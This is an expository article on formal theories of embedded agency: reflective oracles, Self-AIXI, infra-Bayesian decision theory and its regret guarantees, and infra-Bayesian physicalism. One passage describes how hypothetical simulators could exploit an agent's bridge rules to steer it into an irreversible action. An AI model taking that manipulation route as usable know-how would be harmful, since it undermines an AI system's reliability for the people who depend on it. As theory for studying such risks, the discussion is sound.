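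A grain of truth is not enough if the players do not know the game. Suppose the first player in matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads. The first wins two rounds in three and the second wins one in three, though either could do better. If each player starts out nearly certain that departing from its routine leads to zero reward forever, neither ever tries anything else, so neither sees evidence that it is wrong. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this with Thompson sampling. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. Players who do this come arbitrarily close to best replies in any computable game.

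These results all assume that the players share one oracle, which fills in missing probability in the same way for everyone. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for separate agents, though they suggest it might suit members of a common culture. The assumption is more natural for a single agent that uses one oracle to reason about both itself and its world. Such an agent can still learn a world that uses no oracle, because the hypothesis class includes all computable worlds.

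### An oracle for the agent's own forecasts

Meulemans and colleagues object that a reflective oracle assigns probability to outputs that no program has produced. The resulting mixture still converges in computable worlds, but it differs from Solomonoff's, in which programs that produce no output contribute nothing to the forecast. They instead propose a reflective universal inductor, a mixture over programs that can query an oracle about the mixture's own forecasts. This definition is circular, like that of a reflective oracle, and their main technical result is that a consistent solution exists.

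| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does program $T$ output 1 with probability above $p$? | Does the mixture give the next bit a probability above $p$? |
| Missing probability | The oracle assigns it to 0 or 1 | It stays missing |
| Priors | Agents can have different ones | All agents share one |
| Questions to the oracle | No limit | For each output bit, a limit that the program computes in advance |
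| Planning | Over an unlimited future | Approximate, over a finite number of steps that can grow with time |

Meulemans and colleagues interpret the remaining missing probability as the chance that the whole universe, including the agent, ceases to exist.

In both constructions, the hypotheses are called universes, and they produce the agent's actions as well as its percepts. This changes what an agent believes about others that resemble it. Suppose an agent's program is 1,000 bits long and the world may contain a second agent. A universe with two unrelated agents of this length needs about 2,000 bits, while a universe that runs the same program twice needs little more than 1,000. The Solomonoff prior therefore strongly favours a copy of the agent over any particular unrelated agent of that length. Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that, on any universal machine, the prior weight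 of some pairs of policy and environment exceeds the product of their separate weights by an arbitrarily large factor.

The agent's own choice is then evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more point by defecting. But an agent that thinks the other player is similar enough to make the same choice with probability 0.9 expects 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 from defecting, so it cooperates. Critics of evidential decision theory will say that the agent is choosing the action that would be good news about the other player, even though its choice has no effect on that player. Meulemans and colleagues regard such reasoning as rational for an agent that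 is part of the world it predicts.

### Sink or swim

Including oneself among one's hypotheses raises a question that AIXI never faces, which is whether to trust one's own future choices. Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI in 2023. It keeps one mixture $\xi$ over environments and another, $\zeta$, over policies that might be its own, and it updates both as it goes along. At each step it chooses only the present action, and it assumes that $\zeta$ will produce the later ones:

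$$a_t \in \arg\max_a V^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t}a)$$

The hope was that Self-AIXI would come to act like AIXI. At first it optimises a single step. As $\zeta$ learns that the agent does this, it predicts a better future. Optimising one step on top of that prediction amounts to planning two steps ahead, and so on. Catt and colleagues had to assume that Self-AIXI's policy is in the class it considers, and gave no class for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues show that programs with a reflective oracle form such a class.

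Wyeth also studies an agent that combines joint AIXI with reflective oracles. It uses a single mixture for actions and percepts, and again chooses one action at a time. With the oracle, a joint mixture differs little from two separate ones, because each assigns every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other assigns. An agent that starts with either can learn whether it is part of its environment. Without the oracle, joint AIXI does much worse and may not even learn that its percepts echo its actions.

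The other assumption in Catt and colleagues' argument concerns actions that the agent doesn't take. Wyeth's "sink or swim" example illustrates how this assumption can fail. An agent on one island wants to reach the next. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0. AIXI plans to jump and then swim, so it expects 1. An agent that predicts its own later choices expects jumping to be worth the probability that it will then swim. If it puts that probability at 0.4, it stays and never finds out that it would have swum.

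Meulemans and colleagues prove that this kind of failure extends beyond one example. For any fixed number of planning steps, some universal machine and some computable environment together prevent the agent from ever converging to the policy that is best by its own standards, even though its hypothesis class contains the true universe. This refutes a conjecture by Catt and colleagues. The agent does converge if it plans further and further ahead, but it then assumes that it controls more and more of its future actions.

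That assumption can be just as harmful. Wyeth describes a robot, suggested by Samuel Alexander, that cleans up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. Suppose that working properly in such a room is worth 1, misbehaving is worth 0, and staying outside is worth 0.3. If the radiation makes the robot misbehave four times in five, going in is worth only 0.2 on average. AIXI plans its future actions but does not predict them, so it keeps going back in, each time intending to work properly. An agent that predicts its own actions learns to stay outside, because of the same self-doubt that keeps the swimmer on the island. Wyeth and Hutter developed an alternative that does not change how AIXI plans. At every step, the agent recalculates what it would have done at each earlier step and attributes any difference from what happened to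 the environment.

Ideally, an agent would be capable of both kinds of behaviour and would trust itself where experience supports it. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent behaves nearly optimally in a deterministic environment if it is nearly certain that it will follow its own policy. The post now marks this theorem as broken, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take. Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

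The swimmer shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.99 to the hypothesis that it follows its policy, which is to stay, and 0.01 to the hypothesis that it jumps and sinks. If it considers jumping, only the second hypothesis is consistent with that action, so jumping appears worthless. The agent stays, as the first hypothesis predicted. Its policy may well be to swim if it finds itself in the water, but its confidence in that policy does not help it evaluate the jump.

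### A string of bits on the world's tape

In all these theories, the agent's actions still have a reserved place in the history. Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) removed that reserved place. It starts with an agent whose code and memory the environment can read and overwrite, but whose code still runs on a separate computer of unlimited power. It then removes the separate computer, so the environment's own rules carry out whatever computation the agent does. The environment is a machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent.

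Write $\pi_t$ for the string on the agent's tape at step $t$, $u$ for a utility function and $\rho$ for the probability that the environment turns the earlier strings into the next one. The value is

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Unlike the formulas for AIXI, this one has no maximum over actions. The only choice is the initial string, which is limited to a given number of bits, and the best agent is the string with the highest value. Whoever writes that string makes the choice, and Orseau and Ring point out that the programmers are also part of the environment.

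They illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed local rules. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern called its "heart", and utility is 1 as long as the heart survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart. If one arrives with probability 0.1 at each step, a passive square lasts ten steps on average, while a square that deflects half of them lasts twenty. Given enough cells, the best square may need to learn about its surroundings and respond to them intelligently. After the first few steps, there may be no clear boundary between the agent and the rest of the grid.

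This approach embeds the agent more completely than the other theories discussed here, but its formula no longer includes the agent's own hypotheses. The distribution $\rho$ expresses what the designers know about the world, and the initial string need not represent $\rho$ or $u$. If the string contains a model of itself, it does so only because the model helps it score well. Wyeth and Hutter grant that the approach seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they suspect that it assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence. It does at least let us ask which part of a computation is the agent, a question that infra-Bayesian physicalism tries to answer.

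### Unlimited computation

The main objection to reflective agents is that they have unlimited computing power. Emmy is smaller than her world, while a reflective agent evaluates infinitely many programs, some of which simulate agents like itself. Limit computability is little help to an agent that has to act by a deadline. A reflective agent would also have no use for a calculator or a notepad, so the theory can't explain why a real agent would want one. Wyeth and Hutter call this limitation serious and add that it is unclear how such an agent would treat the prospect of self-improvement.

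Wyeth replies that being part of the world and having limited computing power are separate problems. Radiation would corrupt the robot's actions however fast its processor was, and a faster processor would not be enough for the robot to know whether to trust itself in the water. Wyeth therefore thinks it is worth first asking how an embedded agent with unlimited computing power would behave, and considers the problem of limited computation so hard that solving it would come close to solving artificial intelligence.

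The reply works for the robot, whose problem does not depend on how much it can calculate. It works less well when an agent's calculations have physical effects. In a game devised by Nate Soares, a box holds ten prizes and allows each agent to take one. An agent could get all ten by breaking a code, but the calculation produces heat, and the box destroys the prizes if it detects too much. Wyeth answers that an approximation to AIXI that controls its own calculations could learn from experience that they produce heat. That seems right, but such an approximation has limited hardware, and the theory of the unlimited agent does not describe it.

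Wyeth also concedes that the whole approach risks being a "theory of nothing". Any agent inside a world with limited computing power is limited too, so an embedded agent with unlimited computing power can exist there only as the limit of a sequence of increasingly powerful agents. That limit may depend on how quickly the agent's computing power grows compared with that of the rest of the world.

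## What changes when a hypothesis describes only part of the world?

Emmy lacks a reflective agent's unlimited computing power, so she cannot hold a complete description of her world in any format. She can still know that a hot stove burns and that the shops close at six. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have been developing since 2020, builds hypotheses from this kind of partial knowledge. Each hypothesis specifies some features of the world and leaves the rest open, and the agent plans for the worst case that the hypothesis allows.

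### Sets of distributions as hypotheses

In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about research on AI risk, Kosoy gives the example of an infinite sequence of bits. Suppose an agent suspects that every even bit is 0 and has no idea about the odd ones. Its hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that give probability 1 to the even bits being 0. In some of these distributions the odd bits are fair coin tosses, in others they are the binary digits of π, and in others they encode which programs halt, a sequence no algorithm can compute.

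A Bayesian could average over this set, but the average would be a single distribution that gives every odd bit a definite probability. Since the agent also has to compute its predictions, Kosoy argues that Bayesian agents dogmatically and falsely believe that the whole world is easy to compute. The infra-Bayesian agent assumes only that the even bits are easy to compute.

A credal set is a nonempty set of distributions that is convex (every mixture of two members is also a member) and closed (it contains the limits of sequences of its members). The core of a semimeasure is one example. The term comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes such a set as a committee whose members each have precise opinions.

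Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define the expectation of a payoff $f$ under a credal set $\Psi$ as the lowest expectation that any member gives it:

$$\mathbb{E}_\Psi[f] = \min_{\mu \in \Psi}\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]$$

The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expectation. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.6. A bet that pays 1 on heads has a worst-case expectation of 0.3, so the agent prefers a guaranteed 0.4. A Bayesian who thought every value in the range equally likely would expect 0.45 and take the bet.

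A bet that pays 1 on tails does worst when the chance of heads is 0.6, so it is worth 0.4. The values of the two separate bets add up to 0.7, although holding both guarantees a payoff of 1. If the coin cannot react to the agent's choice, the agent can toss a second, fair coin to decide which side to back. It then wins with probability 0.5 whatever the first coin's bias, which is better than the minimum probability of 0.4 from always backing tails.

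Now suppose the agent may guess each bit of the sequence or pass. A correct guess earns 1, a wrong guess earns nothing, and passing earns 0.4. Suppose also that the odd bits are completely unconstrained, so they may depend on the guess. Random guessing then no longer helps, and the best policy is to guess 0 on the even bits and pass on the odd ones, which guarantees an average of 0.7 per bit.

Solomonoff induction, whose hypotheses are ordinary programs, learns to predict the even bits of such a sequence even if the odd ones follow no computable rule. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* notes that this follows from a theorem of Lattimore and colleagues. The proof is difficult, though, and the post lists the version in which the even bits are only probably 0 as an open question. In infra-Bayesianism, the regularity in the even bits can be a hypothesis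 by itself.

An agent can have many partial hypotheses $\Psi_i$, with prior weights $w_i$. It averages over the hypotheses and takes the minimum only inside each one:

$$\sum_i w_i \min_{\mu \in \Psi_i}\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]$$

Suppose the agent gives half its weight to the coin described above and half to a coin whose chance of heads is exactly 0.7. The bet on heads is then worth 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5, and the agent takes it. Merging the two hypotheses into one credal set, in which the chance of heads lies between 0.5 and 0.65, gives the same answer.

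### Keeping to a plan

Learning from evidence is harder with a set of distributions than with a single one. The naive approach is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution separately, but this can make an agent regret its plan.

Suppose either Ann or Bob is running a prize draw, and the agent has no idea which. Someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, the agent receives 1 if Ann is running the draw and nothing if Bob is. On tails, the agent chooses between a guaranteed 0.5 and a ticket that pays 1 if Bob is running the draw and nothing if Ann is.

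| Plan for tails | Expected payoff if Ann runs the draw | If Bob runs it | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the ticket | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Take the sure 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |

Before the toss, the agent plans to take the ticket. After the coin lands tails, an agent using the naive rule abandons this plan, because the ticket may now pay nothing while the alternative pays 0.5 for certain. The ticket was a hedge against Bob running the draw, since the agent would have gained on heads if Ann ran it, but the naive rule no longer counts what happens on heads.

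To repair this, Kosoy and Appel attach two numbers to each distribution. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give a version for finite problems. An affine measure, or a-measure, consists of a distribution $\mu$, a scale $\lambda$ and an offset $b$, neither of them negative. It gives the payoff $f$ the value

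$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$$

An infradistribution is, roughly, a set of a-measures, and the value of a payoff is again the lowest that any member gives. A credal set is the special case in which every scale is 1 and every offset is 0. When an event $L$ occurs, the agent conditions $\mu$ on it in the usual way and changes the two numbers:

$$\lambda \to \lambda\,\mu(L), \qquad b \to b + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-L)f]$$

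In the second expression, $L$ is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The scale measures how strongly each distribution predicted the event, and the offset is the payoff expected in the branch that did not happen.

After tails, both scales in the prize draw are 0.5. The offset is 0.5 for Ann and 0 for Bob. The ticket is therefore worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 under Ann and 0.5 × 1 + 0 = 0.5 under Bob. These values are the same as in the original plan, so the agent keeps to it. A final rescaling gives a constant payoff of 1 the value 1 and a constant payoff of 0 the value 0, without changing the order of the options.

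If the set has only one member, the update reduces to Bayes' rule. Otherwise, as Kosoy acknowledges, how the agent should update depends on what it wants and on what it would have done if things had gone differently. Unlike a Bayesian agent, an infra-Bayesian agent therefore can't keep its beliefs separate from its aims.

Kosoy prefers an equivalent description without the pairs, in which an infradistribution is a rule that assigns a value to every payoff function. The rule has to be monotonic, so that a better payoff never has a lower value, and concave, so that a blend of two payoffs is worth at least the same blend of their values. For example, half of the bet on heads plus half of the bet on tails is worth 0.5, while the average of their separate values is 0.35.

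### Predictors and Nirvana

In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has already guessed whether an agent will take only an opaque box or both that box and a transparent one. The transparent box holds 1. The opaque box holds 10 if the predictor guessed that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The usual hypotheses in reinforcement learning, which map actions and past events to observations, cannot represent a box whose contents depend on the agent's policy.

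Kosoy's solution is to treat the predictor as if it could write down any prediction, and to add a rule that the agent enters "Nirvana", a state of infinite reward, if it ever falsifies the prediction.

| Agent takes | "Opaque box only" predicted | "Both boxes" predicted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | 10 | Nirvana | 10 |
| Both boxes | Nirvana | 1 | 1 |

Nirvana is never the worst case, so the agent plans as if the prediction will be right and takes only the opaque box. Without the rule, an agent whose choice was wrongly predicted would get 0 from taking only the opaque box and 11 from taking both, so it would take both to be sure of getting at least 1. No observation can contradict the rule, because it applies only when the prediction is wrong, which never happens with a reliable predictor.

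Kosoy introduced infinite reward, or Nirvana, as a hack. In a later version, it follows from treating a false prediction as a contradiction. The set of possible next states can be empty after a false prediction, and the minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention.

The same method works for counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 on heads. On tails it pays the agent $1,000,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth $499,950 on average, yet an agent that sees heads and then considers only that outcome will refuse. Kosoy states that if such a game repeats and the right hypothesis is in the prior, an infra-Bayesian agent converges to the policy that was best before the coin toss.

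The device fails in a variant of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the second box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both, it leaves the second box empty. The agent then never sees that box full, so it cannot falsify the prediction and reach Nirvana. The theory requires that nothing depend on what the agent would do in a situation of probability zero, a condition that Kosoy and Appel call pseudo-causality. Adding a little noise, so that the second box is sometimes full regardless of the prediction, restores the right answer with a small loss. Kosoy is not sure that adding noise has any deeper justification.

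### What a learner can guarantee

Appel and Kosoy consider an agent that acts for $T$ rounds. A hypothesis $M$ assigns each action $a$ a credal set $M(a)$ of distributions over observations, and $f^M(a)$ is the worst-case expected reward of that action. An environment $\theta$ satisfies $M$, written $\theta \models M$, if the distribution it uses always belongs to the set for the agent's action. It may change from round to round and react to anything the agent has done. The regret of a policy $\pi$ is

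$$\text{Reg}(\pi, M, T) = \max_{\theta\,\models\,M}\Big(T\max_a f^M(a) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]\Big)$$

So the agent is compared with someone who knows $M$ but not how the environment will behave where $M$ leaves its behavior open. If every credal set has one member, this definition reduces to ordinary regret. A class of hypotheses is learnable if, for long enough horizons, some policy makes the regret per round as small as we like for every hypothesis in the class.

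Low regret gives a guarantee even in worlds that no hypothesis fully describes. If the true world satisfies $M$, the agent earns at least what $M$ guarantees, minus the regret. If the world satisfies several hypotheses, the highest guarantee applies. In the guessing game, the hypothesis that anything can happen guarantees only the 0.4 for passing, and the even-bits hypothesis guarantees 0.7. The class may also contain a hypothesis that adds to the even-bits hypothesis the claim that bits 1, 5, 9 and so on are always 1. If that hypothesis is true, a low-regret agent eventually averages at least 0.85.

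Hypotheses of the form above treat every round alike, and learning theorists call the problems they describe bandits. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* shows that any class of such hypotheses is learnable when there are finitely many actions and observations. The learner plays the action with the best average reward so far and keeps trying the others forever, but less and less often. If some action is guaranteed to give an average reward of 0.6, its observed average cannot stay below 0.6 for long, so the learner ends up playing either that action or one whose observed average is at least as high.

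This helps in worlds that contain other agents. Players with reflective oracles must all share one oracle, which Kosoy finds strange. An infra-Bayesian player can leave its opponent's strategy unspecified. In matching pennies, it shows heads or tails with equal probability and wins half the rounds on average, whatever the opponent does. For games in which the players' interests partly coincide, Kosoy offered only a conjecture about what such agents would do.

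When a hypothesis describes only part of the world, a guarantee of low regret can still allow absurd policies. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* shows this with an agent that has learned that a stove burns. Suppose a burn adds 1 to the agent's loss, a rainy day adds 3, and the agent's only hypothesis leaves the weather open. The worst case is rain every day, a daily loss of 3. Consider a policy that touches the stove whenever sun and rain have strictly alternated so far. In that weather it loses an average of 1.5 a day to rain and 1 to burns. The total of 2.5 is still less than the worst-case loss of 3, so the policy has almost no regret.

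Adding the hypothesis that every second day is sunny rules out the stove-touching policy, because under that hypothesis the agent can limit its loss to 1.5 a day, and the policy loses 2.5. So the agent needs hypotheses that account for most of the good things that happen to it, and nobody has said which class of hypotheses would be rich enough for the real world. The post calls the current guarantees "pretty weak", though better than the classical ones.

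### Traps

Some classes of hypotheses are not learnable. One such class contains two worlds. In the first, going left on the first step leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and going right leads to 0 forever. In the second, these rewards are swapped. An agent that goes left with probability $p$ has a long-run regret per step of $1-p$ in the first world and $p$ in the second. These regrets add up to 1, so at least one of them is one half or more, however long the agent runs.

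Learning theorists call such an irreversible mistake a trap. The agent can learn which way is safe only by trying one, and that attempt may itself be the irreversible mistake. Partial hypotheses do not help, because an ordinary environment is a hypothesis whose credal sets have one member each, so the same pair of worlds is a counterexample in both theories.

Theorists therefore assume that there are no traps. One result covers worlds with finitely many hidden states, provided the agent can get from any state to any other whatever happens in the part of the world that the hypothesis leaves open. Real life has many traps, such as death. An agent that faces a trap can still maximise its expected reward under a prior, but it isn't guaranteed to eventually do nearly as well as if it had known the truth.

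### Experiments with two levers

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner and published their results in May 2026. The learner handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no lasting states. An infradistribution can have infinitely many members, but the learner stores only the corners of the set, since the minimum always occurs at one of them. With a single a-measure, it matched a Bayesian agent exactly on four two-lever problems, as the theory requires.

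Next, an unknown mechanism reset each lever's chance of giving a reward of 1 at every step, keeping the first lever's between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second lever, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per step. At worst, when the first lever's chance was 0.7 and the second's was 0.4, it missed out on an expected 0.3 per step. A classical agent certain that the first lever was better could miss out on 0.5. But Aryal and colleagues gave the classical agent that certainty, and they note that with a uniform prior it would also have picked the second lever.

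Their most informative test involved a rare catastrophe. One lever gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agents did not know which was which. In risky worlds, each pull of the better lever also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The reported regrets imply that this chance was 1 in 100 and that each run had 100 pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent left open whether the world was risky and had an ordinary prior over which lever was better. The Bayesian agents started with a definite probability that the world was risky. Some were "greedy" and always pulled the lever with the higher expected reward, while the others used Thompson sampling.

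| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Bayesian's prior for "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
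| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

Each pull of the dangerous lever loses 9.6 on average, so the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled it only once in a risky world. The greedy Bayesian did exactly as well when its prior was right, but terribly when its prior was badly wrong, giving a probability of 1% to something that was true 99% of the time. Worst-case planning limited the infra-Bayesian agent's losses in risky worlds, but in mostly safe worlds its median regret was about a hundred times the greedy Bayesian's, because it pulled the worse lever almost every time.

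### Which problems are tractable?

A regret bound limits how much reward a learner loses, but not how long its computations take. For example, Appel and Kosoy prove that a learner can keep its regret to about $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$ after $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, but their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a case that is. In their October paper, the actions (or "arms") and the outcomes are points in two balls, $x$ and $y$, and the reward is linear in both. Each hypothesis is a list of linear equations, $Cy + Bx + d = 0$, that the average outcome has to satisfy. A shop's price might determine its expected total sales in two towns, for example, but not how the total divides between them. The learner knows the form of the equations but not the numbers in them. (A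 technical condition keeps the solutions from merely grazing the edge of the ball of outcomes.)

The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that represents the combinations of arm and average outcome it considers possible. The ellipsoid starts too small, so the learner underestimates how bad outcomes can be. It plays the arm that looks best in the worst case until the average outcome falls outside the ellipsoid, then enlarges the ellipsoid to fit. It needs only about $\log T$ enlargements. The learner may never discover some of the freedom the equations give the environment, but it loses nothing if that freedom is never used.

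A simple version that plays each arm for a fixed number of rounds has regret of about $T^{2/3}$. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved this to about $\sqrt{T}$ with a version that stops as soon as the evidence against the current ellipsoid is strong enough. Over a million rounds, this reduces the regret from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Both versions run in polynomial time, and no learner can achieve regret that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$.

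Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent) instead of a ball, if the arms form a general shape with flat faces, or if the equations may multiply the arm by the outcome. In all three cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best arm is easy given the hypothesis, but learning the hypothesis is hard. If the arms rather than the outcomes form a simplex, an existing algorithm for adversarial bandits is fast enough.

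### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Critics suspect that an agent that plans for the worst will use all its resources to defend itself against imaginary enemies, or will base its decisions on unlikely disasters. The second mistake would be like choosing a career by how well it would go if you had a stroke in the next minute.

Kosoy replies that the agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis. It still has a prior over hypotheses, and one hypothesis may put a low upper limit on the chance of a stroke. The agent can learn that this hypothesis holds and plan accordingly, so it is pessimistic only about what it cannot learn.

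Hopeless hypotheses also tend not to affect which policy the agent chooses. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.05 to the hypothesis that anything may happen, under which every policy has a worst case of 0. The values of all policies then shrink by the same 5%, so their order stays the same. A hypothesis can affect the choice only if some policies do better under it than others.

Kosoy mainly argues that planning for the worst case provides guarantees. If the world satisfies a hypothesis in a learnable class, the agent eventually gets at least the best worst-case payoff achievable under that hypothesis. Planning for the best case gives no comparable guarantee. An agent with limited computing power that planned for the average case would have to assume that the universe is both simple and easy to compute, which Kosoy considers false. The infra-Bayesian agent only needs the universe to have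 some simple, easily computed regularities that it can exploit.

This answers the worry about strokes, but the lever experiments show how much depends on what a designer puts inside a hypothesis. Aryal and colleagues put "safe" and "risky" into one set, and their agent lost reward in every safe world. If they had made them two hypotheses with prior weights, the agent would have been an ordinary Bayesian, exposed to the danger of a bad prior. There is also a learner with low regret under both hypotheses, since every class of bandits is learnable, but it needs many pulls. It takes about a hundred pulls to find out whether a lever has a 1-in-100 chance of disaster, and these agents had only a hundred.

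## How does infra-Bayesian physicalism find an agent inside the physical world?

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave most of the world undescribed, but it still predicts what the agent will observe. Theories of physics, in contrast, describe fields and particles everywhere and do not mention any particular camera or pair of eyes. To turn such a theory into a hypothesis for a Cartesian agent, we have to add bridge rules. These specify where the agent is in the physical world, how the fields and particles there determine its observations, and how its actions affect those fields and particles.

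### What bridge rules cost

The laws of physics may be short, but no simple equation leads from quantum fields to the brightness of each pixel in a robot's camera. To predict what the camera records, a physical hypothesis also needs bridge rules that connect the physical state to the pixels, and these may well be longer than the laws themselves. A prior that favours short programs therefore assigns a lower probability to the true account of the world because of its bridge rules. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy (2021) presents a theory, developed with Appel, whose hypotheses need no bridge rules.

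Kosoy and Appel argue that the penalty can harm AIXI because learning to act can take far longer than learning to predict. If the bridge rules take 2,000 bits, then by the doubling argument they add at most 2,000 mistaken predictions, after which the agent has learned them. But if an agent gets a reward only for entering the right 20-bit password, each failure rules out just one of about a million possibilities, so it needs half a million attempts on average. And even if an agent rarely mispredicts, one of its few mistakes may be disastrous.

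In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an interview on AXRP, Kosoy describes a stranger problem. Someone throws a towel over an AI system's camera, and every pixel goes black. The system must then consider the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels are black, at which point the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, changes. Suppose this exception adds 20 bits to the hypothesis, giving it about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics. Earlier observations can't have lowered that ratio, because the two hypotheses made the same predictions until the towel landed. To a physicist, a millionth is absurdly high, because "this camera is dark" is an enormously complicated condition to state in terms of particles, and the camera has no special role in the laws of nature. The exception takes so few bits to describe only because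 the hypothesis is written in terms of what the agent sees.

Kosoy also argues that a Cartesian agent cannot reason about its own origins. We count our own existence as evidence for evolution because evolution explains it, and we then use the theory to predict, for example, that bacteria will become resistant to antibiotics. A Cartesian agent takes its own existence for granted, so it doesn't look for an explanation. Kosoy's argument seems slightly overstated, since AIXI could adopt a program that simulates evolution because the program predicts fossils and resistant bacteria well. But AIXI could not count its own existence as further evidence.

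Finally, bridge rules make an agent easier to manipulate, a danger described by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Suppose intelligent beings in some other possible universe want to influence ours. They simulate everything our agent observes and write the results somewhere easy to locate, such as a row of particle spins. The hypothesis that the agent lives in their simulation then needs much simpler bridge rules than the true hypothesis does. If it is 100 bits shorter overall, it starts out about a million trillion trillion times as probable. The simulators can match reality until an important moment and then make a false prediction that leads the agent to do something irreversible. The other universe need not exist for this to happen, because the agent is responding only to its own prior.

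### Beliefs about programs and physics

A physicalist hypothesis describes the world from outside, and the agent then searches this description for its own program. For the search to work, the hypothesis has to cover both the physical world and the outputs of programs. It has two parts:

- a set $\Phi$ of possible physical states, each of which may be a complete history of the world;
- a joint belief $\Theta$ about which physical state is real and what every program outputs.

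A computational universe assigns an output to every program, and $\Gamma$ is the set of all computational universes. With two programs that each output 0 or 1, $\Gamma$ has four members: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Only one of these is mathematically correct, but an agent that hasn't done the calculations doesn't know which.

The belief has to be joint because the outputs of programs are connected to physical events. Suppose the agent is about to type 7 × 9 into a calculator and does not yet know the product. Its hypothesis may allow both "the product is 63, and the display shows 63" and "the product is 65, and the display shows 65". If the agent trusts the calculator, the hypothesis excludes "the product is 63, and the display shows 65".

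Like a credal set, $\Theta$ is evaluated by its worst case, which here is the highest expected loss among its members. These members are contributions, which are like probability distributions except that their probabilities may add up to less than one. If a contribution belongs to $\Theta$, so does every smaller one. Smaller contributions are useful because the theory often requires deleting possibilities without scaling up the probabilities of the rest.

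Hypotheses in infra-Bayesian physicalism are about programs, whereas in Hutter's theory they are written as programs. AIXI might use a program that prints the digits of π to predict a sequence of observations, but it has no beliefs about what that program will print. A physicalist agent can be uncertain about the program's output and can ask whether anything in the world depends on it. Hypotheses about programs can also be written as programs themselves. For the prior over physicalist hypotheses, Kosoy suggests adapting Solomonoff's construction to machines with an oracle whose answers the hypothesis leaves open, but the 2021 work doesn't define such a prior.

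### Programs that never return an output

It is unclear what output a computational universe should assign to a program that never halts. The 2021 version uses a finite set of programs with a finite set of outputs, and assigns every program an output whether or not it halts. According to a footnote, the true computational universe is then not well defined, but this matters little.

Kosoy justifies this convention in the interview with Filan. If a program never halts, no observation will ever show whether its output is 0 or 1, so the agent stays uncertain about an output that does not exist, which does no harm. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), a later exposition and revision of the theory, keeps the convention and reads each entry as a conditional of the form "if this program halts, its output is such-and-such". No event can contradict that conditional if the program never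 halts.

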